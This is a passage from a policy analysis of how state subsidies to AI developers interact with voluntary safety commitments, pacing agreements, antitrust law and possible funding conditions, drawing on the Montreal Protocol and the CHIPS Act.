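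Many signatories also gave up very little, because their models are too small for the safety chapter to apply. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Mistral Large 4 took about twice that many and SK Telecom's model about a fifth, according to the earlier rough estimates. A subsidy that pays for larger training runs can therefore bring a follower under stricter rules if it offers its models in Europe.

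It is too early to judge how well the signatories have complied. The law's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, gain access to models or order recalls until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Future of Life Institute found no public Mistral policy on reporting incidents to governments. But reports under the code go to regulators, so Mistral could comply without outsiders knowing.

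### The endorsements of 12 September

Amodei published his essay on pacing at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September 2026. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, although he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct at 7 p.m.

Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

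The four men also agreed to different things. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, as ABC News reported. Musk and Hassabis supported the essay without naming any step their companies would take. None of them defined "slow" or said what would start or end a slowdown, or what would happen to a company that broke its word. David Sacks still challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know they had only wanted regulatory capture.

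OpenAI cancelled the release of a model later that month, and Anthropic announced in November that it was pausing pretraining for six weeks. Each company decided alone, and neither decision bound the other laboratories. The four companies were evidently few enough to agree on a direction in a day, but that was not enough to produce a joint limit on how fast they developed AI.

No follower endorsed the plan. Cohere attacked it the next day and Mistral within the week, but they were responding to a published essay. Nobody had offered them terms, such as an exemption until they caught up, so their reaction is weak evidence of what they would do in a negotiation.

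### The White House accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino describes four layers of control that the accord recommends for any company training and deploying frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from getting into other computer systems in unintended ways.
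2. A team inside the company checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the auditors.

The accord does not limit the pace of development. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of these practices, though OpenAI's controls had not prevented the Hugging Face breach. An outside auditor might catch such weaknesses, but the accord lets each company choose its auditor.

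Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. By early December the accord was barely two months old, so there was little evidence whether the companies had added anything to their existing controls.

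All six signatories are American, and the US president had called the meeting. He could offer them a lighter alternative to regulation, and his government had shown in June that it could restrict their sales abroad. Amazon and Microsoft signed in Seoul but not in Washington. The list may be short simply because the White House wanted only those six to take part, so it is poor evidence that an agreement with more signatories would have failed.

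### The four episodes compared

In the table, a dash means that a developer did not participate. For Seoul, "published" and "did not publish" refer to the safety framework each signatory promised.

| Developer | Position | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | 12 September 2026 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leader | Published; later weakened its pause pledge | Signed | Proposed pacing | Signed |
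| OpenAI | Leader | Published; later weakened its pause pledge | Signed | Endorsed pacing | Signed |
| Google | Leader | Published; later weakened its pause pledge | Signed | Endorsed pacing | Signed |
| xAI | Leader | Published | Signed the safety chapter only | Endorsed pacing | Signed |
| Meta | Private follower | Published; later weakened its pause pledge | Refused | — | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Private followers | Published | Signed | — | — |
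| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Chinese followers that have not signed | — | — | — | — |
| Cohere | State-backed follower | Published | Signed | Opposed the next day | — |
| Mistral | State-backed follower | Did not publish | Signed | Opposed within a week | — |
| Naver, G42 | State-backed followers | Published | — | — | — |
| Z.ai, Technology Innovation Institute | State-backed followers | Did not publish | — | — | — |

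The least demanding commitments generally have the most signatories. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, which let them set their own thresholds, and the strictest chapter of the European code does not apply to most of its signatories. Only four leaders endorsed pacing, which would cost them revenue. Barrett's work on treaties is consistent with this pattern. But the White House accord also required little and had just six members, so an agreement's demands alone do not determine its size.

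Meta's choices suggest that who hosts an agreement affects whether a developer signs it. Meta refused to sign the EU code in Brussels but signed the accord in Washington a year later, although both concern internal controls and safety checks. It may have preferred its own government, or a document that no regulator could enforce. Mistral, which is based in the EU, signed the EU code, which is consistent with the first explanation.

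If the case against subsidies is right, followers will refuse to cooperate. The table supports this for pacing, since the only listed developers that openly opposed the September plan were state-backed followers. The evidence is much weaker for documentation and testing, where Cohere has a better record than xAI and a more consistent one than Meta. A subsidy that created another developer like Cohere would probably do little harm to a testing standard, but it could do more harm to a pacing agreement if the new developer came close enough to the frontier for its refusal to matter.

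Even the opposition to pacing may have little to do with public money. Black Forest Labs, which also signed the European code, objected too, as did other European technology companies without a government stake. In this small group, the effect of subsidies is hard to separate from the effects of being European and being behind the frontier. A better comparison would follow one developer before and after it received public money. Cohere may eventually make this possible, because it had made its Seoul and European commitments before Canada invested.

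### The antitrust barrier

Antitrust law is an obstacle to pacing among the leading developers, and would be even if Mistral and Cohere did not exist. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", including those between only two competitors. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are normally illegal per se, and a joint pause would be an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

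A court that did apply the rule of reason might still reject safety as a defence. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, cites a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to the argument in AI cases, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who weren't the companies' customers, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

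The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that works in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the danger and reduce it.
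5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because the companies have no agreement, but each has little reason to expect the others to stop. A formal agreement to pause carries the most legal risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend legally than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test still reduces another company's output.

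According to cartel theory, agreements hold better with clear terms, shared information and penalties for cheating. These features would also help prove in court that the companies had made an agreement. A pause that is safe from antitrust law is therefore likely to be easy for competitors to break.

The barrier is lower for other kinds of safety work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum reported in February 2026 that they had done so but did not disclose which companies had shared what. Antitrust law may also help explain the form of the White House accord, which leaves each company in control of its own models and does not limit anyone's output.

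### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei's September essay asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an earlier attempt in Congress to include an exemption in that year's defence legislation.

US officials have been sceptical of AI companies' requests for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for more regulation and an exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump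 administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Lawyers disagree about how much the companies need a waiver. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at V&E, argues that several existing routes give them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to argue over whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

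Felstead suggests that the antitrust agencies could explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. This would only partly reassure the companies, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. A law requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds would solve more of the problem, because developers obeying a law are not conspiring. It would also cover developers that never agreed to pause, if they are subject to American law. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but unlikely in the near term.

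### The consumer lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the endorsements, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages, and they hope to represent other customers in a class action. CBS News covered the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The court appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026.

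Stan reports that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

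An obvious weakness of the case is that "Dario is right" contains no terms of an agreement, and a company may praise a competitor's idea without agreeing to act on it. Lehane's statement that three of the companies had worked together for weeks may be more useful to the plaintiffs, depending on what the companies worked on. The plaintiffs would also have to show that customers lost something, for example because a better model was delayed.

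Even a weak antitrust suit can discourage coordination. If a slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $10 each, the damages would be $200 million. American antitrust law would triple that to $600 million, and each member of a conspiracy can be liable for the whole amount. The leading developers could afford that sum, but it would be more than half of Canada's investment in Cohere. A smaller developer might therefore have a good reason not to sign a pacing agreement it supported.

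If subsidised followers stayed outside the agreement, the leaders could find it slightly easier to defend in court. Under the rule of reason, a court would weigh the harm to customers, and a slowdown by four companies does less harm to customers who can switch to Mistral or Cohere. If a court treated the slowdown as illegal per se, the presence of other suppliers would make no difference.

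## Conditions that could tie subsidies to safety

Antitrust law limits what rival companies may promise one another, but a government can write safety duties into its contract with a developer. If such duties work, the terms of a subsidy could matter more than whether the developer receives one. In the earlier example, a large subsidy to a European developer cut the leaders' room to slow down from 8 months to 5 if the developer stayed outside the agreement, but did not reduce it if the developer signed. Governments have attached conditions to funding to protect the ozone layer and to limit chipmaking in China. The terms of recent AI subsidies in Canada, South Korea and the European Union require very little on safety.

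### Paying countries to join a treaty

Members of an agreement can pay an outsider to join if they gain more from its restraint than it loses by joining. In the earlier example of ten countries, restraint cost a country 1 and gave every country 0.4, and only three countries signed. A fourth would lose 0.6 by joining, but the three members would gain 1.2 between them. If each paid it slightly more than 0.2, all four would be better off.

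The 1987 Montreal Protocol works partly like this. It requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as CFCs. China and India would not join until richer countries agreed to help pay for the change, and governments set up the Multilateral Fund in 1991 to provide this money. Developed countries contribute on an agreed scale, totalling $175.2 million a year for 2024–26, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

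By the end of 2025 the Multilateral Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 developing countries, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). That is about four times what Canada has committed to Cohere alone.

In return, the recipients accept a timetable. For example, they have to cut their use of HCFCs, which replaced CFCs, to 97.5 percent below a baseline by 2030. The Fund pays only the incremental cost of complying, so a refrigerator maker can get money to convert its production line but not to build a bigger one. The Fund also sets a cut-off date for each group of chemicals, such as September 2007 for HCFCs, and won't pay to convert factories that opened later. Otherwise a country could build polluting factories to collect money for closing them.

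Countries report their production and consumption every year, and the Fund pays for checks on the figures. It releases money in instalments, and in the HCFC plans it holds back a tenth of the funding for refrigeration servicing until the final year. A United Nations handbook on the treaty includes a procedure for countries that miss their targets, and responses can range from help and warnings to suspending some of a country's treaty rights.

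According to the panel, HCFCs and a later group of substitutes, HFCs, are the only chemicals under the protocol that countries may still make and use. The Fund is only part of the reason, because the protocol also restricts trade with non-member countries in the chemicals it covers, and companies developed affordable substitutes.

Reporting also failed at least once. In 2018 scientists found from atmospheric measurements that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries had reported ending production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the Fund had paid to close CFC plants. The panel's estimates for 2027–29 include money for more monitoring stations. Such stations can detect CFC emissions, but a secret training run would leave much less evidence.

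The Fund pays countries to give something up, whereas a catch-up subsidy, such as Canada's to Cohere, pays a developer to build more. For AI, the closest equivalent to the Fund would be for the leading countries to pay for a follower's safety tests, security and delays. The cost of delay would be the hardest to estimate, because nobody can verify how much Mistral would have earned from a model it held back. The scheme would also need a cut-off date like the Fund's, or governments could create new developers to collect payments for restraining them.

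### Limits on chipmakers' expansion in China

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gives chipmakers grants and loans to build factories in the United States. Two conditions limit what recipients may do elsewhere, as NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) explains:

- For ten years after the award, a recipient may not materially expand its chipmaking in a "foreign country of concern", which in practice mainly means China. There are exceptions for older types of chip. The recipient has to notify the government before any significant expansion there, even one it believes the rules allow.
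- A recipient may not knowingly do joint research with certain foreign organisations, or license technology to them, if the technology raises national security concerns.

Increasing a factory's capacity by more than 5 percent counts as a material expansion, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST CHIPS Program Office Finalizes Material Expansion Scope in CHIPS Act Funding*. If a company breaks either condition, the government can reclaim the entire award or impose a smaller penalty.

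The expansion limit applies to the recipient's whole corporate group, so a company can't avoid it by building through a subsidiary. A safety condition on an AI subsidy would need to be similarly broad. If it covered only models trained with public money, a developer could do its riskiest work on a privately funded model.

The research condition exempts work on technical standards. Chip companies had argued that American firms would lose influence if they could not serve on international standards bodies alongside Chinese companies. An AI subsidy could likewise restrict technology transfer without stopping developers from agreeing on safety tests with foreign competitors.

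Intel's award shows which conditions last. By mid-2025 Intel was losing so much money that it might not have met the terms of its funding, according to ETCentric's *U.S. Is Taking 10 Percent Intel Stake in Equity for Grants Deal* (2025). In August the government converted $8.9 billion of promised support into shares. It dropped the project milestones, its claim on some of the profits and most other restrictions. But it kept the limits on foreign expansion and joint research, and may still demand repayment if Intel breaks them, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025).

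Congress wrote the surviving limits into the Act, while the milestones were in a contract that the Commerce Department could amend. A safety condition might therefore last longer in legislation than in a funding agreement. The limits may also have survived because they cost Intel less than the milestones did. The government has not yet had to show whether it would reclaim billions of dollars from a struggling company in which it holds almost 10 percent of the shares.

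### What AI subsidies ask for now

The published terms of the Canadian, South Korean and EU programmes do not require recipients to pass a safety test, admit outside evaluators or join a pacing agreement. Unpublished contracts may include further conditions, and programmes in Britain, the United States, India, Japan, France, Switzerland and China may have different terms.

The only safety term Canada sets is that Cohere will "keep working with" the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The Prime Minister of Canada doesn't mention any tests, deadlines or how much access the institute would get.

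South Korea's competition tests safety but gives it little weight. In the first round, the country's AI Safety Institute helped assess safety as part of a benchmark worth 10 points out of 100, according to Digital Today. In the second round, safety was one of seven areas in a benchmark worth 15 points, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). If the seven areas had equal weight, safety was worth about 2 points, less than the 5-point gap between the best and worst teams in the user evaluation. The published criteria include no minimum safety score.

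South Korea's subsidy competition includes a minimum standard of independence. The ministry dropped Naver Cloud for failing that standard, although its total score would have kept it in the competition. The government is evidently willing to enforce a condition it cares about, even if that means excluding a large company.

The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge comes closest to having a safety requirement. It offers one European project up to 2.5 percent of the computing power in the EU's public supercomputer network for a year, to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters. Applicants must commit to complying with the EU's AI Act, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. This commitment adds little, because the Act already applies to any developer that offers a model in Europe.

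The winner might not have to follow the Act's strictest rules, which normally start at 10²⁵ training operations. The organisers want a modular design that uses only some of its parameters at a time. A model that used 40 billion at a time and trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the threshold. The winner must also publish the model's parameters, according to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*. Publishing them serves openness, but nobody could then recall the model if it proved dangerous.

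### Four ways to attach safety to the money

The table compares four designs with having no subsidy, except that it compares the multinational project with separate national ones.

| Design | Number of developers | Distance behind the leaders | Incentive to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety conditions on public computing power | Same or slightly higher | Shrinks, but testing takes some time | Strong while the developer needs the public machine |
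| Payment in stages after outside evaluation | Same or higher; falls again if failing developers close | Shrinks more slowly than with unconditional money | Strong at first, then weaker as less money remains |
| One multinational project | Lower | Shrinks the most | Depends on what the founding treaty requires |
| Support only for applications or safety research | Same | Roughly unchanged | Little direct effect |

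**Public computing power.** The operator of a public supercomputer could require anyone training a large model on it to let a safety institute test the model before release. The operator can see how much computing power each user consumes and can cut off anyone who breaks the rules. But a user with its own chips can leave. Mistral trained its newest model in its own data centres, and SK Telecom used its own chips. The condition would mostly bind small developers far from the frontier, so it would help spread testing as a norm but add little to a pacing agreement. Europe's planned gigafactories could change this if they offered more computing power than a developer like Mistral could afford. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites a European Commission estimate that each will need an investment of at least €4–5 billion.

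**Payment in stages.** If Canada paid its C$1.6 billion in four equal parts, each dependent on an outside evaluator's report, Cohere would stand to lose C$1.6 billion by failing before the first payment, C$400 million by failing before the last, and nothing after that. By then, its models would be more capable than when the payments began. The government could make the last payment the largest, or keep the right to reclaim the whole sum for ten years, as the CHIPS Act does.

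South Korea already pays in stages. The three teams that survived the second round will each get six months' use of chips worth about ₩40 billion (roughly $29 million), according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. Making entry to the next round depend on a safety score would be a small rule change, but it would give developers a reason to train for the test. During the second round, critics suggested that entrants might have tuned their models to the published benchmarks. The testing company checked at the ministry's request and found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Safety evaluators would still need to keep some tests secret and change them often.

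**One multinational project.** The Oxford blueprint for joint development would replace several national developers with one. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting a pause, the chance that four leaders and three national projects all accept is 48 percent. Replacing the three projects with one raises it to 59 percent. But the joint project would have more money and would probably get closer to the frontier. If the leaders could otherwise slow down by up to 8 months, a joint project 5 months behind them would shorten that limit, whereas three national projects 14 months behind would not. Pooling would help a pacing agreement only if the member states committed the project to the agreement, preferably in the founding treaty, before any of them had a successful model to protect.

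South Korea has considered a national version, in which a special purpose company would develop frontier AI. It had not decided by the end of September 2026 (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The government plans to start a separate frontier programme in March 2027 with about ₩4.7 trillion, or roughly $3.4 billion (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The programme's budget is almost nine times that of the existing competition, so its terms will matter much more.

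A government can also fund medical software, translation or safety research instead of frontier models. The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute, funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It has more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about 3 percent of Canada's commitment to Cohere.

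Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give the standard economic case for such spending: free riding may leave companies doing too little safety work. They also warn that some safety research improves capabilities. Support for applications can indirectly fund frontier development too, because a developer that receives public money for hospital software can spend more of its own on training. A government worried about losing access to American models may not accept this design, since it would still depend on them.

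### A company too important to punish

All four designs assume the government would enforce its terms, but a government that has spent a billion dollars on its country's only serious AI developer may not want to ruin the company over a missed safety test.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied a similar problem in socialist economies, where state-owned firms could make losses year after year because the government always covered them. He called this a soft budget constraint. A firm that expects a rescue has little reason to avoid the behaviour that would make one necessary. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maskin, Kornai and Roland, 2003) reviews the large literature that followed, which also covers banks and companies in market economies.

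Even a competent, honest government might keep paying a developer that breaks the subsidy's conditions. Suppose it has paid C$1.2 billion of a promised C$1.6 billion when the developer releases a model without the required tests. If the government withholds the last C$400 million, the company will fail, and the country will lose jobs and technology worth C$700 million. Paying is then the better choice, even though the government would have done better to convince the company at the start that it would refuse. Because the company can predict that the government will pay, it ignores the threat to withhold the money.

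The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how much this matters. Suppose the developer also receives a subsidy worth w in every period, and after a breach the government stops paying with probability p. Keeping the agreement then pays if

δ ≥ 1/(2 + pw).

Without a subsidy, the developer keeps the agreement only if the weight it puts on the future is at least 0.50. A subsidy of 1 lowers this threshold to 0.33 if breaking the agreement is certain to end the subsidy, but only to 0.48 if the chance of that is 10 percent. If the developer would keep the money either way, a subsidy of any size has no effect on its decision.

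Several things would make a threat to withdraw funds more believable.

- **Alternatives.** South Korea could drop Naver Cloud because it had other teams to support. Even so, it immediately opened a new place for which Naver could apply. Having alternatives conflicts with the aim of keeping the number of developers low, and South Korea's own leverage will shrink as it cuts the field to two.
- **Support that keeps its value.** If a government takes back time on a supercomputer, it can give that time to someone else. If it punishes a company whose shares it owns, it loses money itself.
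- **Small penalties.** A government is more likely to delay one payment by three months than to cancel the whole programme, and a company will take the smaller threat more seriously.
- **A decision by someone else.** An independent evaluator could control the release of each payment, or a law could require repayment after a breach. Ministers would then have to intervene publicly to save the company. Airbus faced a regulator of this kind in the US Federal Aviation Administration, which had no stake in its success.

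A multinational project would be harder to rescue because several governments would have to agree to pay. It would also be harder to punish because its members would have no other developer to turn to.

Ownership deserves care because Canada has chosen to buy shares. Under the share purchase that Intel (2025) announced, the US government took no board seat and no special right to information, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A shareholder with so few rights would struggle even to find out whether a company was keeping its safety promises. But the government also received a warrant, an option to buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. A similar warrant could let a government buy more of an AI developer cheaply if the developer broke a safety commitment. The other shareholders would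 bear much of the cost, and the company would keep operating.

Even a credible threat to withdraw a subsidy has limited force against a company that can do without the money. Mistral could probably replace its public investors with private ones, who might ask for no safety conditions. Conditions have the most force when a developer could not survive without the subsidy, which is also when an unconditional subsidy would do the most to create a new rival.
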